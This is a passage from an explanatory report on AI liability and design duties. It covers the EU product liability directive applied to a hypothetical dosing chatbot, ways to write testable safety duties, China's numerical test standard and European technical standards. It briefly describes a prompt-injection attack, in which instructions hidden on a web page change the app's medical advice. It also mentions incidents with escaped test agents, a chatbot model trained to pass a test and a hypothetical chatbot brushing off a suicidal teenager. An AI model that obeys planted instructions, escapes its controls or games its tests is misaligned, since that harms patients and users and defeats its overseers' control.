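The directive also gives claimants somebody to sue inside the EU. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and the directive's definition of an authorised representative seems broad enough to include this representative. An app store is liable only if it leads the average consumer to believe that it, or a trader it controls, is supplying the app,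 and then fails to name a responsible company within a month.

A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product and supplies the result counts as its manufacturer. If the German company had fine-tuned an open model on medical texts, it could escape liability as a modifier by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't affected. This would be hard to prove, since fine-tuning can change a model's answers on almost any subject. Even with that proof, the company would be liable as the maker of the app.

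### What counts as defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The first part resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, and the directive lists circumstances they have to take into account. Several of these matter for AI:

- **Reasonably foreseeable use.** This includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A patient who asks a medicines app about a drug missing from its official list is using it foreseeably.
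- **Learning after release.** If the app remembers that she takes her vitamins daily and applies the same schedule to methotrexate, the company remains responsible for having designed it to learn.
- **Cybersecurity.** An attacker might hide instructions on a web page that the app reads, and so change its advice. If the app was defective because it was open to this attack, the attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce the company's liability to the patient.
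- **Mandatory safety rules.** Courts must consider relevant product safety requirements, as well as recalls and other interventions by the authorities.

A warning to consult a doctor can't make an otherwise defective app safe, and the company can't exclude its liability in its terms of use. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective, so the woman can't prove a defect just by showing that an update fixed the problem.

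Language models raise a further difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an expert puts her question to the app 1,000 times and gets the dangerous answer 12 times. If patients ask 60,000 such questions a year, that rate would produce about 720 dangerous answers, which few people would accept from a dosing app. If the rate were one in a million, the company could argue that pharmacists make mistakes more often. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. The comparison with pharmacists is also imperfect, because a pharmacist who makes one mistake doesn't repeat it to every other patient.

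### Getting the evidence

The woman has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Most of the evidence about the defect is on the companies' computers. Once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Her chat log and hospital records should be enough to make the claim plausible.

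The order can cover documents that don't exist yet, if the company can compile them from evidence it holds. For example, the woman could request a table of every test question about medicines taken weekly, with the app's answers. The court can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. It can protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents and hearings, which is more balanced than letting the company withhold the documents. The company can also request evidence, such as the woman's prescription.

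Reed Smith warns that companies may have to disclose communications with their in-house lawyers, because many member states don't treat those lawyers' advice as privileged. A European developer therefore can't count on keeping its tests secret by running them through its legal department.

### When a court presumes the defect or the cause

Even with the documents, a claimant may not be able to show why a model with billions of parameters gave one bad answer. The directive therefore provides several presumptions, which the defendant can rebut.

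| What the court presumes | What the claimant has to show | In the dosage case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | The company won't hand over its test results |
| Defect | The product breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm | The company never validated the app for weekly medicines |
| Defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | Arguably the answer itself, since any pharmacist would see that it was wrong |
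| Causation | The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes such damage | Her injuries are typical of an overdose |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or the link is likely | Experts can't explain the model's answer |

A design rule helps her most under the second presumption. An app intended for managing doses is probably a medical device, and the EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to manage the risks of their software and validate it. Suppose the disclosed documents show that the company tested the app only on medicines taken daily. She no longer needs an expert to establish how safe the public expects such an app to be. Instead, she has to show that the regulation required a test the company didn't do, and that the rule exists to protect patients from errors of this kind.

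The company could try to rebut the presumption by running the missing test now and showing that the app passes, but her chat log would be strong evidence to the contrary. The company could also dispute causation, for instance by showing that her doctor had mistakenly prescribed a daily dose and she was already taking it before she asked the app.

A breach of the AI Act can also trigger the presumption, but only if the duty already applies and protects against the harm the claimant suffered. The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices until August 2028, and with them some of the help that the directive would have given claimants. The duties for systemic-risk models apply now, but they aim to prevent large-scale harm. A court might well decide that a developer's failure to test whether its model would help with nerve agents is irrelevant to one patient's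 overdose. Breaking a commitment in the Code of Practice wouldn't trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary.

The last presumption in the table matters most for a general chatbot that no specific safety rule covers. Under a recital, the claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works, or why that makes the case hard to prove. She must still show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", a word the directive doesn't define. German judges normally have to be close to certain before they find a fact proved. If the evidence left a German judge 65% sure that the app caused the overdose, the claimant would lose under the ordinary rule but could win with the presumption.

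The European Union presents this in the recitals as a way to avoid reversing the burden of proof. For language models, the practical difference from a reversal may be small, since almost every claim will be technically complex. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That could conflict with the directive, which generally prohibits national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

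### What she can recover

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used even partly for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. An anxiety disorder counts if a doctor certifies that it affects the person's general state of health and could require therapy, but being upset doesn't. A user who develops a diagnosed disorder after months with a companion chatbot could claim without any physical injury, though proving that the chatbot caused it would be difficult.

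An injured person can recover lost wages and medical costs. National law decides whether they can also recover money for pain and suffering, so compensation for the same injury may be higher in one country than in another. Member states can't cap the total. As Januschewsky notes, the old €500 threshold for property damage is also gone, so people can now bring small claims over damaged belongings.

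An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product was placed on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new expiry period.

### The defences

The American developer can avoid liability for its component by proving that the defect came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions. This defence might succeed if the app company had told the model never to refuse a question about doses, but the app company would still be liable. A court could reduce the woman's compensation if she ignored a clear label on the packet.

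Complying with the law is a defence only if compliance caused the defect. A company that has done everything the AI Act requires can therefore still be liable for an unsafe product.

The most important defence for new technology is that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer must prove this, and the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a start-up can't rely on its own engineers' ignorance of the research.

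This defence looks weak in the dosage case. Developers have long known that language models invent facts, and testing the app on a list of weekly medicines would have exposed the error in an afternoon. The defence would be stronger if the model failed only after an odd sequence of messages that no known testing method could have found. But the relevant knowledge includes anything that becomes accessible while the manufacturer still controls the product. If researchers publish a method in June 2027 that reveals the fault, a company that still runs the app in September can't rely on the knowledge available in February.

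Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so. Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith. The app company could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany on the same evidence.

### Why updates extend liability

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it launched the product. For example, a kettle maker isn't responsible for a fault that a repairer introduces later. This defence doesn't work for software that the manufacturer still controls, and the ability to supply updates counts as control.

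Suppose the app gave correct advice in February, an update on 1 May introduced the error, and the woman took the wrong dose in June. The app company can't defend itself by showing that the February version was safe. The result is probably the same if the American developer changed the model on 1 May without telling the app company, because the app company had agreed to let the developer supply that part of its product. The app company could then try to recover the money from the developer, so its contract should require the developer to give notice of model changes.

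A manufacturer is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, but not if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

These rules are harder to apply to downloadable weights than to hosted models. The developer can publish a corrected version, which may count as the ability to supply updates. If courts decide that publication ends control, developers will have some incentive to publish weights, though they would still be liable for defects present at release, including missing safeguards.

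### Free and open-source software

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity. If a university shares a model on those terms and the German company builds it into the app, the woman can sue the company but not the university.

Free software doesn't automatically qualify for the exemption, because supplying it can still be a commercial activity. A recital gives the example of software supplied in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service would probably be outside the exemption, although the directive doesn't mention this case. Januschewsky takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website, but admits some doubt. The AI Act's separate open-source exemption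 depends mainly on the licence and the model's risk, so a developer can qualify for one exemption and not the other.

### Losses outside the directive

Only people can claim under the directive, so a business harmed by an AI system has to use other laws. The directive also doesn't impose liability for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A freelancer who loses €20,000 because an AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice has no claim under it, and neither does an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

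Such claimants can still rely on contract, data protection or equality law, or on national rules about fault. The freelancer would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the payment, without the help of the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions.

The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped with that proof. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. They would also have presumed the link between a developer's breach of a duty of care and the system's output if the claimant proved that the breach had occurred, that it had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. The proposal covered financial loss and discrimination wherever national law allowed compensation for them, and businesses could have used it too.

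The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Its formal reason was that it foresaw no agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The dispute revived in October 2026, after the summer's incidents with escaped test agents. In a parliamentary debate, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers development and testing, and accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please President Trump. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, and Virkkunen takes the same position. But the division isn't simply between left and right. In *Is Europe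 Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists the German centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's argument doesn't address compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine a developer, but it gives an injured person no right to damages, and a fine doesn't repay the freelancer's €20,000. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the product liability directive for the attack on its systems either, because it is a company. A better reason for leaving the proposal withdrawn is that the directive already covers death and injury, the most serious harms, and no court has yet applied it to an AI system. But a rejected job applicant would still have no claim under the directive, because no court ruling can extend it to discrimination.

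## Ways to write a testable design duty

Under the product liability directive, a judge has to decide whether a chatbot was as safe as the public can expect, but legislators have set no numerical threshold. The developer had to make the same judgement before release. Legislators can write a more exact duty so that developers know in advance what to do, but such a duty is also easier to satisfy without making anyone safer.

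### Five forms

Most design duties take one of five forms or mix several. Colorado's duty of reasonable care, which legislators repealed in May 2026, was a general standard. The EU's Code of Practice mainly requires a process. California requires a specific feature, a reminder for minors every three hours. China sets numerical thresholds. Medicines regulators go further and require manufacturers to prove a product is safe before selling it.

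| Form | Evidence of compliance | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Whatever persuades a court, such as test records, experts and competitors' practice | A judge or jury, usually after someone is hurt | Developers find out years later what it required |
| Required process | Documents showing that the developer took each step | The developer, with a regulator checking the file | A company can compile an excellent file on a dangerous model |
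| Required feature | The feature works when an inspector tries it | Anyone who can open an account | The feature may be present but useless |
| Numerical threshold | A test score | Whoever writes and marks the test | The score can improve while the model doesn't |
| Proof before release | Evidence that convinces an official | The official | Refusals can be slow or arbitrary, and some things can't be proved |

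The forms also differ in who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under a general standard, a model of unknown safety stays on the market because someone normally has to prove that the developer was careless. A rule that requires the developer to prove safety first would keep that model from being sold.

### One duty written five ways

Suppose a legislator wants to regulate how a chatbot responds to a teenager who talks of suicide.

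| Form | The duty | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standard | Take reasonable care that the chatbot doesn't contribute to a teenager's suicide | Almost any serious fault, including one no legislator thought of | Little in principle, but it usually works only after a death |
| Required process | Before each release, assess the risk with a child psychiatrist and correct serious faults | A company that never looked | A company that looked and wrongly judged the risk acceptable |
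| Required feature | When a user mentions suicide, show the number of a crisis line | A chatbot that offers no route to help | Hints, and a chatbot that shows the number but goes on encouraging the user |
| Numerical threshold | Give no encouragement or instructions in 3,000 test conversations | A chatbot that often fails in situations like those tested | Rare failures, and situations missing from the test |
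| Proof before release | Admit no one under 18 until a regulator accepts that the chatbot is safe for them | A chatbot whose developer can't explain how it behaves | Faults that the evidence doesn't reveal |

For example, a 15-year-old might spend three hours on homework with a chatbot, then write that everyone will be better off without her after Friday. If the chatbot replied that wanting peace is understandable and returned to the homework, the company wouldn't have breached the feature duty, because she never mentioned suicide. It wouldn't have breached the process duty either if it had considered such hints and documented why it thought the risk was low. The threshold test would detect the fault only if it included hints late in long conversations. A court applying the general standard could consider all of this, but only if somebody sued.

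A duty to prove safety would be very hard to meet, though it seems the most protective. Suppose five in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubled this rate would need about 470,000 teenagers using it for a year and another 470,000 not using it. No ethics committee would approve that trial. The developer would have to offer test scores and expert opinions instead, so the duty would become a threshold or a process with an official in charge. The official would have a reason to be too cautious, because the public would blame the regulator for a death after approval but would rarely notice a teenager whom a rejected chatbot might have helped.

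The best duty for this case is probably a combination. A legislator could require the crisis-line feature, which is cheap and easy to check, and set a threshold for the failures that testers can count. The general standard should still apply alongside both, so that a company can't defend the reply about Friday by saying that its system passed the test.

### England's standards for schools

A legislator can also state an outcome and let companies choose how to achieve it. England tried this in January 2025 with guidance for suppliers of AI to schools and colleges. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) described its expectations as "focused on outcomes". For example, it expected products to prevent users "effectively and reliably" from generating or accessing harmful content, but a supplier could build its own filter or add another company's.

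This leaves room for better methods, but the guidance gives no figure for "effectively and reliably". A supplier whose filter stops 90% of harmful content and one whose filter stops 99.9% could both say they comply. A duty to achieve an outcome is hardly more exact than a duty of reasonable care unless there is a way to measure the outcome.

A year later, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) dropped the sentence about not prescribing methods and added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Many of its demands are now for specific product features. Products for learners should give hints before full solutions, avoid phrases such as "I think", and end a session at a time limit that the pupil can't override. They should also detect signs of distress, including mentions of suicide, sudden increases in night-time use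 and repeated refusals to end a session. They should then direct the pupil to human help, and can also alert the school's safeguarding lead. The department's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* referred to high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between chatbots and self-harm.

The new version would help the girl in the example more, because it covers patterns of behaviour as well as words. But it sets no limit on false alarms. Suppose ten pupils in a school of 1,000 are in danger, and the software detects nine of them but also flags 5% of the other pupils. The safeguarding lead would receive 59 alerts, about 50 of them false. One person could deal with that many in a term but probably not in a week, and some of the false alerts would be about pupils revising late before an exam.

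The standards are guidance, and suppliers mostly judge their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the department to develop the standards, but a school reading the table has only Teachmate's word that it complies. The department also recognises that the text needs explaining. It is working with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*.

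### China's numerical standard

China has the most detailed numerical rules for generative AI. They first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee. The current version is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the filing that providers of public chatbots must make with the authorities.

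Both versions list the same 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to discrimination, trade-secret violations and harm to someone's physical or mental health. The main figures are also the same. The pass marks were all requirements in 2024, but the 2025 text keeps two of them in its main body and moves the others to an appendix of methods "for reference".

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Status in the 2025 text |
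|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | None given | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Requirement |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean | Reference |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% clean | Reference |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks | Pass mark is a requirement, sample is for reference |
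| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused | Reference |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused | Reference |

A provider that finds 6% prohibited material in a sample from a website can't use that site, even if it could filter out the bad pages. If the figure is 4%, the provider can collect the data but must then filter it. The filter doesn't have to be perfect, because a set of one billion documents could contain 20 million bad ones and still pass both checks on the training data.

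The two refusal tests are the best part of the design. A developer that made its model refuse everything would pass the first test but fail the second. A similar pair of tests would discourage overblocking in Europe and the United States.

The 2024 document let providers assess themselves or hire someone else to do it. If they assessed themselves, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign the report. A provider could use a method that didn't conform if it proved the method was equally safe. This exception is a sensible way to keep a numerical rule from blocking better techniques.

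In practice the authorities have asked for more than the text requires. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the written minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee of a Hangzhou company who said that officials audited the company in its own conference room and failed it without a clear reason. The company consulted its peers, guessed what to change and passed the second time.

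It is therefore unclear whether China has a test with published pass marks or a licensing system. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that two leading scholars disagree. Angela Huyue Zhang notes that many companies now only have to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan reaches essentially the opposite conclusion. The process worked like a licence for the company in Hangzhou.

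### What the Chinese test measures poorly

The score gives every failure equal weight, so a rude remark about somebody's occupation counts as much as instructions for suicide. The reference method requires at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on each of the others, including harm to health. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 on health, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and a model could get all ten wrong and still score 99%.

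A model could fail every question about risks to the rights of individuals and still pass. The standard lists seven such risks, including defamation, invasion of privacy and harm to health. With 20 questions on each, they make up 7% of the question bank, so a model that got only these questions wrong would score about 93%, well above the pass mark.

The list of questions to refuse is only required to cover the political and discrimination risks, so a 95% refusal rate may not measure how a chatbot handles self-harm. Refusal would also be the wrong measure for self-harm, because a chatbot that tells a suicidal teenager it can't discuss the subject would be counted as refusing correctly even though it turned away someone who needed help.

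The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter, so it is less alarming than it looks but also a poor guide to what users see. Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, so a good deal of it must come from later stages.

Woo cites researchers outside China who say that Chinese chatbots are less likely than American ones to steer people towards self-harm, but this doesn't show that the thresholds are the cause. Woo also quotes Sheehan, who said that Chinese chatbots can be easier than American ones to jailbreak in English. *Translation Snapshot*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models.

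### What a clean test proves

A chatbot that passes every test may still fail in many conversations. If it fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

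With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the chatbot then has 10 million conversations of the kind tested, up to 10,000 failures would be consistent with that result. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and the developer would need about 4,700 tests with only one failure to keep it at 0.1%.

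The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer writes 30 conversations and has software paraphrase each one 100 times, it has 3,000 tests, but the model may respond the same way to every version of a conversation. In the worst case the developer has only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10%.

A test threshold also depends on the developer reporting every attempt. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a developer tries 20 versions with that failure rate, each on a fresh set of tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no failures. A threshold should therefore come with a duty to disclose all test runs, including those on abandoned versions.

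Chance also affects the result when a rule allows some failures. In China's test of 300 questions, a model that would refuse 93% of such questions has about a 10% chance of reaching the 95% pass mark, while one that would refuse 96% has about a 15% chance of missing it. A larger sample would make both errors less likely, and would take little extra work if software could mark the answers.

### Test prompts and real conversations

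The 3/*n* limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. Test writers tend to use short, clear messages because they have to know the right answer. Real teenagers joke, use slang, make spelling mistakes and change the subject.

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations where a teenager mentions suicide directly, and in 5% where the teenager only hints at it. If 90% of the tests use direct mentions, the measured failure rate is 0.59%. If teenagers only hint at suicide in 70% of real conversations on the subject, the true rate is 3.53%, about six times as high. Running more tests with the same mix would reduce random error but would not correct this underestimate.

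The developer could remedy this by sampling real conversations, but only after release, because a new model has none before then. Even then, the relevant conversations are hard to find. If one conversation in 1,000 with teenagers involves suicidal thoughts, the developer has to search three million to collect 3,000. That is too many for people to read, so the developer needs software to search them, and it will probably miss the same hints as the chatbot. The conversations also contain children's health data, so the developer would need a special justification under the GDPR to use them.

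A regulator could still require a modest version of this, in which trained people read a random sample of recent conversations, including some that the software didn't flag, and the developer uses their findings to rewrite the tests. That would at least correct the tests' mix of direct statements and hints.

### Training to the test

Once a score decides whether a company can sell its product, the company will train the model to get that score. The current Chinese standard even proposes, as one safety measure, building a bank of risky questions, using it to optimise the model and then testing the model again. Training on known weaknesses is good engineering, but if the final test uses the same questions, a high score may mean only that the model has learned the answers.

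Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that agencies in China now coach companies through the official test. Some of that coaching may make the models safer by the state's definition, but no one can tell from the score alone whether a model is safer or was only prepared for likely questions.

The usual defence is for a regulator to keep the questions secret and change them often, but too much secrecy leaves companies guessing, as in Hangzhou. Exam boards solve this reasonably well by publishing the syllabus, the marking scheme and past papers but not the next paper, and an AI regulator could do the same. It would have to run the test itself or hire someone independent, and it would need new questions for each round because a company can record every question its model receives.

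A test's scoring rules need as much care as its questions. If a test of how a chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers only fails it for encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it, the easiest way to pass is to train the chatbot to end the conversation. The test should therefore also fail a chatbot that doesn't direct the teenager to human help.

### Writing the law into the model

Some researchers want AI systems themselves to apply the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and divides it into three approaches. Developers can train a system to comply with the content of laws, so that it refuses, for instance, to write a fraudulent advertisement. They can use methods of legal interpretation to help a system apply vague instructions. Or they can borrow legal structures, such as an agent's duty to ask the client when instructions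 are unclear.

They mainly argue that democratic legislatures make laws in public, while companies mostly write the rules for their models themselves, with little public input. Laws also come with centuries of decided cases, which a company's list of principles lacks. But Kolt and colleagues don't want this approach to replace duties on developers, and they call legal compliance a "lower bound". The example of the teenager shows why. Minnesota no longer has a valid ban on encouraging suicide, so a model that only obeyed the criminal law there could still encourage it.

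Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Compliance*, tested whether training can teach a small model to apply the AI Act and the GDPR. They broke each law into clauses and had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, write one prohibited and one permitted case for each clause. This produced 1,684 cases under the AI Act and 1,012 under the GDPR, half for training and half for testing. The small model, Qwen3-8B, learned first from examples of DeepSeek's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded the right verdict in the right format.

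| Model | Correct verdicts, AI Act | Correct verdicts, GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety filter | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| After learning from DeepSeek's reasoning | 63.7% | 75.7% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.9% | 77.3% |

The training clearly improved the scores, but the final model still got a third of the AI Act cases wrong. DeepSeek also did surprisingly badly on cases it had written itself, so either the cases are very hard to judge or some of the official answers are doubtful. Three doctoral students rated 50 cases from each law, with average marks above 95% for fit with the law, coherence and relevance. That is reassuring, but it isn't the same as having lawyers decide the cases without seeing the answers. The random split may also have inflated the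 trained model's score, because a test case could closely resemble a training case from the same clause.

A more basic limitation is that Hu and colleagues tested whether a model can judge somebody else's conduct. A chatbot might recognise that a reply to a suicidal teenager is unlawful and still write one like it after three hours of conversation. Kolt and colleagues recommend testing what systems do in realistic settings and comparing them with people who perform the same task. A regulator could give the same conversations to a chatbot and to trained school counsellors, and have experts mark the replies without knowing which came from the chatbot. The counsellors' failure rate would be a much better basis for a threshold than a round number such as 90%.

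## Standards and precedents that can define careful design

A legislator can leave tests to a technical standard instead of writing them into a statute. A technical standard is a document in which specialists agree how to build or check something. Most standards are voluntary, so a developer that ignores one breaks no law unless a statute, a contract or a court gives it legal force.

### How a technical document acquires legal force

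The simplest way for a standard to define careful design is for a statute to make it compulsory. Congress did this in 2008 with a toy safety standard that ASTM, a private American standards body, had published for years. Neither Congress nor the EU has done the same with a standard for AI. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards.

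The other routes are weaker.

| Route | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of compliance | A European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal | Authorities have to disprove the compliance of a company that followed it |
| Safe harbour | Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026 | A defence for some companies that follow a recognised framework |
| Contract | A bank requires its AI supplier to hold an ISO certificate | The bank can sue or leave if the certificate lapses |
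| Evidence of reasonable care | A negligence claim | The jury considers whether the developer followed the standard |

A company can choose not to rely on the presumption. The October 2025 draft of the EU's quality management standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a fall detector maker that uses a method it developed itself. That company must then show that its method satisfies the law.

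The Texas act prohibits, among other things, developing AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and also substantially complies with a recognised risk framework; compliance alone is not enough. Colorado's 2024 act had a similar defence until the state repealed it.

### NIST and ISO

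The framework that Texas names comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and a Generative AI Profile in July 2024. Under the framework's four functions, a company assigns responsibility for risk (govern), records what the system is for and whom it could harm (map), tests it (measure), and decides whether to go ahead and with which safeguards (manage). The profile applies these functions to 12 risks, including invented facts, harmful bias and help with weapons, and suggests about 200 actions.

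Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a pass mark. A developer whose model invents facts in 20% of its answers can follow the framework as faithfully as one whose model does so in 2%, provided it tests for the problem, records the result and decides what to do about it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so a federal edit could change a state defence without a vote in Texas.

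ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how a company manages its AI work. At the design stage, the company has to assess risks, consider the effects on people and society, and choose from a list of controls on matters such as data quality and testing. It can leave out a control if it explains why. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets the standard, which makes the standard convenient for contracts, but the certificate covers the company's management and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

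The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It decided against this because the standard has a different objective and concept of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include losing a big customer, while the AI Act deals with harm to other people.

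### What the European standards require

CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies that write European standards, set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21 in 2021. The European Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, all for high-risk systems, so developers of general-purpose models have no standard that would give them a presumption of compliance. They do have the Code of Practice. In *The GPAI Code of Practice*, Gil Gasiola (2025) thought it could become a regulatory benchmark even if some companies stayed out.

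| Document | What the provider does at the design stage | Does it set a level? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Plans the system's life cycle, controls design changes, verifies and validates the system, manages data and suppliers | No | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Identifies hazards and foreseeable misuse, estimates risks, tests, reduces risks and judges what remains | No, the provider sets its own | Draft, out for comment since May |
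| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Checks whether a security measure achieves its goal | Offers objective criteria for that judgement | Draft, publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Builds in records of what the system does | None stated | Draft, publication listed for May 2027 |

EN 18286, the European standard on quality management systems for the AI Act, had no special legal effect until the Commission cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date of that citation. The duty the standard helps with starts in December 2027. Its reach is less clear than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in announcing that "This standard changes everything". The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles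 9 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17, although the Commission has treated Article 17 as something a standard could cover.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) matters more for design. It requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One maker of a triage tool could accept one missed heart attack in 1,000 patients, while another maker could accept one in 10,000. Both could follow the draft if each justified its figure and kept to it. The Code of Practice also leaves the limit to the provider, whereas China's standard sets pass marks.

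### Why the European standards ran late

The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and replaced the request in 2025. In between, the experts were drafting standards for a law that was still changing. They also had to reach consensus among standards bodies from 34 countries. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 meant writing another standard from scratch.

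The subject was also new to product standards, which traditionally deal with injuries and damage. An engineer can measure how hot a kettle's handle gets, but JTC 21 had to decide how a company should judge whether a risk to privacy or equal treatment is acceptable. Its draft standard on risk has an annex on that question.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the cybersecurity draft in the table, went out for comment more than eight months after its due date. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, was more than 15 months late.

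Under an exceptional measure agreed in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote on a draft that their national members approve at the comment stage, publish it, and deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A standard could therefore acquire legal force with flaws its drafters already know about, although the Commission can still refuse to cite it. EN 18286 apparently didn't take this route, since its catalogue entry records a formal vote that closed in June 2026.

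By then the EU was already changing the law to fit the standards. According to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, the compliance burden was heavier than expected partly because standards were late. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has since proposed replacing the whole regulation on European standardisation.

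### The T.J. Hooper

Until good standards exist, a court has to look at what other companies do. The leading American case on this arose in March 1928, when the T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. A gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Other tugs had heard radio forecasts and taken shelter, but neither of these had a working receiver, and most tug owners didn't supply one.

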